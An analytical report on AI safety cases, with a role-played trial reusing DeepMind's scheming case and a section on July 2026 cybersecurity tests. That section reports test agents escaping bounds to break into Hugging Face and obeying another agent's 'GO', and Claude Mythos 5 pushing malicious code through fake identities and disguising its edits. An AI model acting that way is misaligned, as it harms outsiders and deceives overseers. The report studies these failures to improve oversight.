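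People may also leave a power unused. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so. METR did review part of the report, so the omission may have had little effect. But a case that lists a power to investigate or correct should also give a reason to expect the holder to use it, such as a rule that makes the review automatic.

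### Whether the cases cover enough of a system's life

Feakins and colleagues think the cases for advanced AI have a more basic problem than missing details, which is that they deal mainly with the moment of release. In traditional safety engineering, a safety case begins with development and continues until engineers take the system out of service.

Feakins and colleagues give examples of what an earlier start would add. A developer might change its training data so that the model learns less about weapons. Before anyone builds a new design that performs better but hides more of its reasoning, managers might decide whether it is worth the risk. In their own example, which covers deception by the model and its knowledge of weapons, they group the controls for each danger under development, deployment and after deployment.

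They add that researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to the method's record in other industries. If the AI versions leave out most of what those industries do, that record is weak evidence that the AI versions will work. This is a fair point, but it may not weaken the researchers' argument much, because there is little evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

Goemans and colleagues never meant the cyber template to be a whole safety case. They say that a complete case for a frontier model didn't seem feasible in 2024, but that templates for different parts might later serve as building blocks for one. They chose to support release decisions, though they also consider assurances important for earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, and the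 developer in their case keeps testing its safeguards for as long as the assistant is available.

The criticism fits the debate sketch least well, because most of the sketch's argument is about how the developer trains the agent, and that training continues throughout deployment. The criticism fits DeepMind's case much better, because that case infers safety from tests of a finished model and has no procedure for keeping the argument up to date.

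A report meant to cover more than one model may have to leave out useful evidence. Anthropic's first report, the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), omits most of the evidence from after Claude Opus 4's release, including much of the evidence about how the model behaved in real use. The company wanted the analysis to apply easily to later models with similar abilities and risks, and an argument that relied on a record of public use couldn't cover a new model on the day of its release.

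The building-blocks reply also answers only part of the objection. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the work into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training and another for deployment, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Google's accidental penalty, for example, was a training mistake that made the model's written reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it later. A separate deployment case could describe the monitors accurately, report good results from an earlier model and still be wrong about how much they would catch. To avoid this, the deployment case would need an explicit condition that no such penalty had reached the model's reasoning, and someone with access to the training records would have to check it.

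## A customer builds on a developer's safety case: the RobotCorp trial

A business that builds on another company's model has to satisfy itself that the resulting product is safe. This would take much less work if the model's developer supplied a *component safety case*, which covers one part of a larger system and is written so that the maker of the larger system can rely on it. Frontier AI developers don't currently provide these. In 2026, a small team acting for RobotCorp, the imaginary robot maker, tried to use the nearest thing available, Google DeepMind's scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

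The trial appears in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on it over 12 weeks, playing the expert who writes the safety case and the manager who has to decide. No company deployed anything. The trial was mainly meant to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety case, and the reuse of DeepMind's case was part of the scenario.

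RobotCorp's robots share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster and more cheaply. The company already has a safety case for code written by humans, so its safety team has to cover only the new dangers the agent introduces. The risk of injury must be very low, and losses from faulty code must stay below $10 million.

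A role-play can help test whether an argument carries over from one company to another, since that is mostly a matter of logic, but it can't show how often real customers run into trouble or whether a proposed protection works. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the trial and the earlier outside review, so the trial isn't an independent second opinion on DeepMind's case.

### Why the argument didn't transfer

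The team reported three obstacles. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, not use by customers. The claim concerned "severe harm", which the reviewers had read as losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Several defeaters, including some DeepMind had identified, remained unresolved.

The unresolved defeaters are a problem for anyone who relies on the case, including DeepMind. The other two obstacles would remain even if DeepMind's argument were flawless.

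The harm threshold is the simpler of these. A $50 million recall would be a disaster for RobotCorp but still consistent with DeepMind's claim.

The central finding concerns oversight. Let $S$ be top human-level stealth, $A$ basic situational awareness and $H$ severe harm, as before, and let $O_G$ be the oversight inside Google. With its background assumption written out, DeepMind's claim is

$$\big(O_G \wedge \neg(S \wedge A)\big) \rightarrow \neg H$$

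The second premise is about the model's abilities, so it mostly still holds if the customer uses the same version with similar tools. The first premise, $O_G$, is about oversight at Google and doesn't carry over. In the team's words, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Without $O_G$, RobotCorp can't derive $\neg H$. The agent might still cause no harm at RobotCorp, but DeepMind's argument gives no reason to expect that.

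RobotCorp could try to replace Google's oversight with its own. But DeepMind's case doesn't describe Google's oversight in any detail, so RobotCorp can't check that its own is at least as strict. If it is weaker, the test results are also less useful, because a moderately stealthy model might then be able to do harm. Tests showing that a model falls short of the best humans provide little evidence about whether it is moderately stealthy.

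The team concluded that DeepMind's "inability case" was really a control case. The tests of the model's abilities are still inability evidence, though.

DeepMind never offered the case to customers, so blaming the company for the failed transfer would be unfair. The more serious problem is that RobotCorp had nothing better to use.

### How the team changed the question

RobotCorp first planned to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use across the company. After evaluating DeepMind's case, the team decided it couldn't make an adequate argument for that, so it narrowed the plan to a coding agent for the product development team. This keeps the agent away from the people who build RobotCorp's safety systems.

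The team then withdrew the inherited premise that company oversight works as well on an AI as on human employees. The team objected that the premise contains nothing measurable, so no result could count against it and it gives no protection. They didn't claim to have shown that it was false. They replaced the premise with specific protections in RobotCorp's code review and in the robots, each with evidence that RobotCorp would have to gather. RobotCorp's case is therefore openly a control case.

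The new top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim applies to a stated combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not add it to the product until RobotCorp has repeated its checks.

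This rule is much more precise than DeepMind's informal four months, but the team recorded a gap in it. An agent could become more capable by accumulating knowledge of the code and of its reviewers, which wouldn't trigger a new check if the version, software and permissions stayed the same. The rule also works only if the supplier tells RobotCorp when the model has changed.

Finally, the team changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for the protections and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The safety case is therefore an argument that RobotCorp could make a case that the agent is safe if it built the protections and the results were good, not an argument that the agent is safe now.

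This was a sensible move because a company can reverse a funding decision fairly easily, and the team thinks real companies often reframe decisions this way. But it also postpones the difficult part, and one participant worried that it might start a long, perhaps endless, series of similar decisions. If models can deliberately underperform on tests, more testing may never settle the matter, and someone will eventually have to decide despite the uncertainty.

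### Faults in RobotCorp's own case

The team never derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Over a year, four such periods would allow a risk of about 1 in 2,500. If a thousand similar firms accepted that risk, one of them would cause unacceptable harm about every two and a half years. RobotCorp's case gives no basis for judging whether that is tolerable.

The way the team divided the figure is also incomplete:

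| Source of harm | Share of the risk | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | left to a separate case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | left to a separate case |
| Scheming, through product code | 1 in 40,000 | drafted, evidence not yet gathered |
| Scheming, by other routes | none set | outlined |

The first three shares already add up to 1 in 10,000, which leaves nothing for scheming by other routes. Three quarters of the total depends on separate cases outside the project. One of these cases covers the agent's ordinary mistakes, which the chief executive had asked about and which are probably a more common danger than scheming.

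The period is unclear too. The claim covers harm "over the next 3 months", but the definition of unacceptable harm counts losses and injuries over the whole life of the robots. A flaw the agent writes in the second month could injure someone years later. The team acknowledges that suspending the agent does not fix code in robots RobotCorp has already shipped.

The strangest fault is that the team calls DeepMind's inability argument flawed but kept it as a supporting branch. The team admits this is somewhat incoherent and expects to delete the branch. It should, because the branch is now weaker than the original argument. Withdrawing the premise about oversight removed one of its steps. The branch also still includes the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause the harm, which is harder to defend now that the harm is much smaller. For example, Knight Capital's loss from faulty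 trading code was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm but was 46 times RobotCorp's limit.

The team listed 18 defeaters to its own case and had resolved only one. That would be damning in a case for deployment, but it matters less in a case for gathering more evidence. Comparing the case with British guidance on human insiders also revealed omitted risks, such as the agent influencing employees or helping an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems.

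A funding decision depends on costs and benefits, and the team analysed neither. Its method requires the manager to list whatever they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The list for RobotCorp includes the origin of the 1 in 10,000 figure and the cost of declining or delaying deployment. The manager understood neither "at all", and the decision depended on both. The manager must then close the gap, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or not decide. Nobody had derived the figure, so there was nobody to rely on. By the team's own standard, RobotCorp wasn't ready even to decide on the funding.

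The trial ended before its most informative step, testing the manager's understanding. The team designed tests for this, such as finding errors planted in the safety case, but nobody took them.

### Conditions of use in other industries

The team recommends that AI developers supply component safety cases, as suppliers do in other safety-critical markets. A true inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would suit customers best, but the team doubts that anyone can still make one for the most capable models. An alignment case that held in every setting would serve the same purpose, but the team knows of none. The developer's realistic option is a claim that depends on *conditions of use*, which are assumptions the customer must satisfy. Three engineering standards already take this approach.

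IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why a supplier must give the customer written information about a part. The manufacturer knows how the part fails but typically has no direct knowledge of the system around it, the environment or the maintenance. The integrator, who builds the part into a larger system, knows those things but not the part's design. The standard therefore requires a *safety manual* for every part claimed to comply, so a part with a certificate but no manual doesn't comply.

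Even with a manual, the supplier can't say the part is safe. A valve that sticks shut is safe on a fuel line and dangerous on a cooling pipe, so only someone who knows the application can classify the failure. According to a draft of the standard's next edition, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard can apply to a part but doesn't give it a final safety level.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers a situation closer to an AI developer's. A supplier may build a *safety element out of context*, a component for a vehicle whose design the supplier doesn't fully know. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about the unknown parts and derives the component's safety requirements from them. Someone then has to validate those assumptions in the actual vehicle, a step the chipmaker NXP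 covers in its customer training. DeepMind's assumption about oversight could have worked like this if DeepMind had stated it as something for a customer to check.

CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), which covers electronic systems for railway signalling, is the most explicit of the three about how safety cases depend on one another. It has one clause on dependencies between safety cases and another on managing *safety-related application conditions*, which are requirements that the user of a system must meet. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British edition, explains that railways in different countries should be able to accept each other's approvals of generic products, but that this doesn't extend to specific applications.

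Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation makes the same distinction. A generic product's safety case can support an application, but only a case for the specific project can lead to acceptance. By analogy, even an excellent component case from Google would be only one input to RobotCorp's own case.

Conditions of use can also fail. *Safety-Related Application Conditions* (Bitsch, Feucht and Gough, 2009) describes how this happens in railway signalling. Conditions can be too numerous to manage, or so restrictive that they keep a system out of use. Ambiguous wording can itself create a hazard, because the user may never take the measure the supplier intended.

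### Example conditions for an AI model

Suppose a developer sells a coding model called Model M. The developer's component claim is that version 4.1 gets a deliberately harmful change past a qualified reviewer in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts under the conditions below. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| Subject | Condition | What the customer must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.1 with the listed tools and permissions. Any change suspends the claim until someone repeats the tests. | a record of the configuration in use |
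| Permitted use | Writing code for people to review. The model must not control machinery or approve changes. | a list of the systems the model can reach |
| Oversight | A qualified person reviews every change before use, at no more than 300 lines an hour. | review logs and results from planted faults |
| Memory | The model keeps no information from one task to the next. | the relevant settings |
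| Harm | The claim covers sabotage of code. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse by people. | separate arguments for both |
| Period | Three months from the date of issue. | the date of the next review |
| Warnings | The developer reports any finding that weakens the claim within two days. The customer reports suspected sabotage within one day. | a named contact at each company |
| Stopping | The customer can cut off the model's access within an hour. | the result of a timed drill |

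The oversight condition restores the premise that RobotCorp lost. DeepMind assumed oversight in the background, whereas this developer states how much the claim needs, so a customer that can't provide it knows the claim doesn't apply. A vaguer condition, such as "appropriate human oversight", would have the ambiguity that Bitsch and colleagues warn about.

The memory condition covers the gradual growth in ability that RobotCorp's revalidation rule would miss. The warnings condition gives the developer a duty as well, which matters because a customer can stop using a model but can't repair it.

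To support the claim, the developer might run 300 sabotage attempts and find that none gets past the reviewers. Since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, that would give about 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. This holds only if the attempts are independent and reflect the model's full ability, and the developer's reviewers are no better than the customer's at catching sabotage.

Even then, RobotCorp couldn't answer its question from the claim alone. If the agent made 20 independent attempts and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%. RobotCorp would also have to estimate how many attempts to expect and how often a flaw in the code would lead to an injury. The trial team therefore asks developers to supplement their conditions with descriptions of how the model can fail or be attacked, and with test results that customers can use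 to judge how capable an adversary their protections must withstand.

The conditions would also take a lot of staff time to meet. If the agent writes 30,000 lines of code a day, reviewing them at 300 lines an hour takes 100 hours, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. A customer might reasonably decide that the agent isn't worth having, or be tempted to skim. The developer could relax the condition, but it would then need evidence that the claim holds with faster reviews.

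### Where the comparison with engineered parts breaks down

A supplier of electronic components can list the ways a component fails and estimate how often, although the 61508 Association warns that such estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten. No AI developer can do even this for scheming. The standard's software requirements are a better model because they focus on design assumptions, interfaces and the state the software returns to after a failure. A draft of the next edition of the standard's software part, from IEC (2025), still requires a safety manual.

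A larger difference is how much the customer changes the component. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends strongly on its prompts, the documents it retrieves, its tools and how people work with it. They conclude that nobody can assess its safety separately from the surrounding system. Taken strictly, that would rule out component cases for AI.

Narrow component cases are probably still possible. A developer could test a few fixed configurations and make claims only about those, much as the safety manual for a configurable industrial controller lists the permitted combinations. A customer that wanted its own prompts and tools would have to repeat the tests or commission someone else to. Many customers choose a general-purpose model because they can adapt it freely, so they might not want to use the configurations that a component case covers.

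## Model tests that reached outside parties in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests acted against outsiders in two separate events, in which organisations depended on protections that someone else was supposed to provide. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About two weeks later, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

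None of the parties appears to have published a safety case for either test. OpenAI and AISI both describe their safeguards at length without mentioning one. The events therefore test the assumptions that safety cases make, such as that someone will notice a problem and act on it. They don't show that a formal *joined case*, an argument assembled from different parties' safety cases, has failed.

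Both testers had turned safeguards off to find out what the models could do without them. The cyber inability template requires this kind of result, but it covers the risk of releasing a model, not the risk of testing it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them was responsible for most of the later intrusion. During training, agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May.

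On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. An outage on 4 July prompted a closer look and some repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agents were looking for answers to their test questions and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took internal credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part on a smaller scale.

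Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using software in which a language model sorts security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had removed the intruder but didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation. A day later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

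More than a week passed between the first break-in and OpenAI's first steps to stop the tests, which would have broken the seven-day limit in Barrett and colleagues' illustration. Meeting that limit might not have helped much, because the agents broke into Hugging Face and took its data within three days. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

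OpenAI ran the test without most of the protections its customers get. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the standard instructions telling a model to stay within bounds, and the automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on the test either.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. But finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data was taken, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents misused an account on another company's storage service and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

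Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

| | OpenAI (developer and tester) | Hugging Face (outside party) |
|---|---|---|
| Could see | Agents' reasoning and security alerts, but with no monitor reading the reasoning (documented) | The intruder's actions on its own systems, but not the model behind them (documented) |
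| Could reach | The models, their weights and the test environment (documented) | Its own systems and credentials (documented), but not OpenAI's (inferred) |
| Could stop | The tests and the models (documented) | The intruder's access to its systems (documented), but not the tests (inferred) |
| Relied on the other for | Evidence that connected the two investigations (documented) | Keeping test agents away from outside systems (inferred) |

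The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or see why their communication mattered, although another team had observed it in May. One company was both developer and tester, which should have made it easier to act on warnings.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

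In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

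AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so this wasn't an escape. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

Nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, up to three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

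AISI also says that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available. This offers limited reassurance about Mythos 5, because Anthropic supplies the model to invited organisations without the classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

| | Anthropic (developer) | AISI (tester) | Maintainer and GitHub (outside parties) |
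|---|---|---|---|
| Could see | Nothing of the test until AISI shared it (inferred) | Records of every run, but no live view (documented) | The proposed code and the fake accounts (documented), but not the test behind them (inferred) |
| Could reach | The model and its training (inferred) | The test machines, internet access and classifier settings (documented) | The project and the GitHub accounts (documented) |
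| Could stop | AISI's access to the model (inferred) | Every run (documented) | The code change and the accounts (inferred for the accounts, documented for the code) |
| Relied on the others for | AISI to contain a model without its classifiers (inferred) | Anthropic's alignment training to keep the model within bounds (documented) | AISI to keep the test away from real projects (inferred) |

Anthropic and AISI were relying on each other. With the classifiers off, Anthropic needed AISI's environment to prevent harm. AISI had left out explicit limits because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed them. The maintainer, who hadn't agreed to any of this, provided the check that worked.

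### What OpenAI found

OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to test questions that may have no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it. AISI's test had a similar fault, in that some prompts led the agent to think no legitimate solution existed, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs with sound instructions.

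The agents also accepted permission from each other. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June didn't. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart.

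METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's account.

### Replays of the AISI incident

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it whether attacking would do harm.

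After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly made a large difference.

A mistake about the maintainer therefore can't explain all of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

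Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked despite saying that the attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

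Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt. It found that the company's offline monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it. The two incidents were different, so both statements could be true, but a monitor that misses bad behaviour when the model's reasoning seems to justify it would be weak evidence in a safety case.

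### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Some security specialists see little new in these incidents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons from the OpenAI incident: isolate whatever runs code, give machine accounts as few privileges as possible, and watch what they do. It treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argues that tests like AISI's create a path for an attack, and that the first defence is to restrict internet access.

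Much of the evidence supports this reading. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, and AISI left internet access open without live monitoring. OpenAI later found in the same kind of test that its product's software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The replays suggest that a plain prohibition would have prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks.

But the reading doesn't explain why models behaved so differently in the same situation. Anthropic's replays started each model from the same point, so the gap between 83% and 0–13% must come mostly from the models. A security engineer could have prevented both incidents without understanding that gap, but someone writing a safety case couldn't ignore it, because a case that relies on a model's good behaviour needs evidence from long, frustrating tasks as well as from direct questions.

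UK AISI now puts containment first, concluding in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

In both July events, the tester was the one who could end the test. A month earlier, the US government had shown that an outside party can also force a developer's model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

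Anthropic, not the government, disabled both models for all customers, to make sure it complied with the order, according to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June after a review with Anthropic. The order had lasted 18 days.

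The government based the order on export controls, not on an AI safety law. It hasn't published the letter, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 and considered it a narrow problem. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the risk justified the order.

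The order was fast, and it worked because Anthropic hosted the models and complied. But it was also blunt. If it had still been in force in late July, Anthropic would presumably have needed a licence to let AISI, a foreign government body, test Mythos 5. A similar order could cover a model that a company uses only internally, since this one covered employees. But the government would first have to know about the problem, and OpenAI itself didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

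### Rules for testing before release

No law appears to have required anyone to approve either July test in advance. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In the United States, the proposed federal checks aren't law, and California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its scope is disputed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, including those from development, and to report serious incidents. But some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers models still in testing.

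Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the AI Act's rules during a test, but that the Act becomes applicable if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the law gives developers a reason to contain their tests, but nobody checks the containment until it has failed.

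The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would let the Commission act despite the exemption.

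The Anthropic part of the inquiry concerns three incidents separate from AISI's test, in which a testing partner's mistake gave internet access to Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth such incident, which the company found while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

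Timing may also be in dispute, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both July tests. The research exemption seems most likely to apply to the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The exemption looks harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 models, though it tested Sol with fewer safeguards.

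## How sound cases fail when joined, and methods for joining them

In the July incidents, each organisation depended on protections that somebody else was supposed to provide. Even if every organisation had written a safety case, it might not have helped, because cases that are sound individually can be unsound when combined.

To see how, it helps to treat each case as a conditional: if its assumptions $A$ hold, its guarantee $G$ holds. Two parties then bring

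$$A_1 \rightarrow G_1, \qquad A_2 \rightarrow G_2$$

and want to conclude that the whole system is safe, $G$. They need a side-claim that the two guarantees together are enough, $(G_1 \wedge G_2) \rightarrow G$. They also need every assumption in $A_1$ and $A_2$ to be true, either because the other party's guarantee meets it or because separate evidence does. A reviewer who has checked only the two conditionals hasn't yet established either guarantee.

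### Four ways a join can fail

Suppose a bank uses a software company's AI agent to pay its invoices. The company has a safety case that the agent won't pay fraudulent invoices, and the bank has one that its yearly losses from fraud will stay below a limit. Each case is sound by itself. (The bank, the company and their cases are invented.)

*Mismatched scope.* The company tested its agent on domestic invoices, but a fifth of the bank's invoices come from abroad. Joining the two cases requires $S_2 \subseteq S_1$, where $S_1$ is the set of invoices the company's case covers and $S_2$ is the set the bank relies on it for. The agent may handle the foreign invoices well, but neither case includes an argument that it does.

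*Neither party meets a shared assumption.* Both cases assume an up-to-date list of accounts known to belong to fraudsters. The company's agent reads the list from the bank's computers, so the company considers it the bank's responsibility. The bank got the list with the agent and expects the company to update it. Both cases state the assumption correctly, and each party's reviewer could reasonably think the other party is responsible for meeting it. RobotCorp had a similar problem with DeepMind's premise about oversight, because nobody was required to make it true outside Google.

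*Circular support.* The company lets the agent pay doubtful invoices because the bank's clerks check payments. The clerks check only the payments that the agent marks, because they expect it to stop or mark anything doubtful. Each party's assumption is the other's guarantee, so the two cases amount to

$$G_2 \rightarrow G_1, \qquad G_1 \rightarrow G_2$$

Both conditionals are true when both guarantees are false, so the cases are consistent with nobody catching any fraud. AISI and Anthropic came close to this in July, when each relied partly on the other to keep Claude Mythos 5 within bounds.

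Software engineers use a valid form of circular argument in which each party's guarantee for today depends only on the other's guarantee up to yesterday. If both guarantees hold on the first day, they hold on every later day by induction. This argument doesn't work for the bank, because the agent and the clerks rely on each other for the same invoice at the same time.

*Conflicting correction authority.* The company's case is stronger because the company can shut the agent down within a minute if it misbehaves. But the agent also holds suspicious payments for a day, and the bank's case depends on those holds. When the company shuts the agent down, the holds lapse and the bank's payment system sends everything in the queue. Both the company's claim that it can stop the agent and the bank's claim that holds work while the agent runs are true, but the joined case fails only in an emergency,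 when the company has to shut the agent down.

The bank could fix this by making its payment system keep the holds when the agent stops responding. Requiring the company to get the bank's permission before a shutdown would also protect the holds, but it would slow the correction that the company's case depends on.

### How confidence and risk add up

Even when the pieces fit, joining cases changes the numbers. Suppose the overall argument needs three claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts never overlap, they add up to 15%, so the reviewer can be only 85% confident that all three claims hold. If the three claims would all be false in exactly the same circumstances, the figure is 95%. Independent claims come out close to the bottom of the range:

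$$0.85 \le P(\text{all three}) \le 0.95, \qquad 0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

With 20 such claims, independence would leave only about 36% confidence. A joined case can easily have that many.

When safeguards are redundant, harm occurs only if all of them fail. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If the same events defeat both barriers, both fail 1% of the time, which is a hundred times as often, and the second barrier adds no protection.

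Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can make two barriers much more likely to fail together. Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time, one failure in ten has a cause that defeats both, and the rest are independent. The barriers then fail together about 0.11% of the time, since $0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$, which is eleven times the rate if all failures were independent. Such an overlap could easily arise if a developer and its customer each ran a filter built on the same model, since a trick that got past one would probably get past the other.

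Shared causes raise confidence that several needed claims are all true, but they make backups less useful. A reviewer who assumes independence everywhere will be slightly too pessimistic about whether all the claims hold, at least when the doubts tend to coincide, and may be far too optimistic about the backups.

Small risks also accumulate. Twenty independent risks of 0.5% each give

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

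A policy that accepted any single risk below 1% would accept all twenty. The cyber template presumes that the total risk is acceptable if each separate risk is. To justify this, it would need an argument about how many risks there are.

### Agents that are safe only apart

The bank's problems came from assumptions about people and procedures. Two AI agents that are harmless separately can also be harmful together because of their capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with the smallest possible example.

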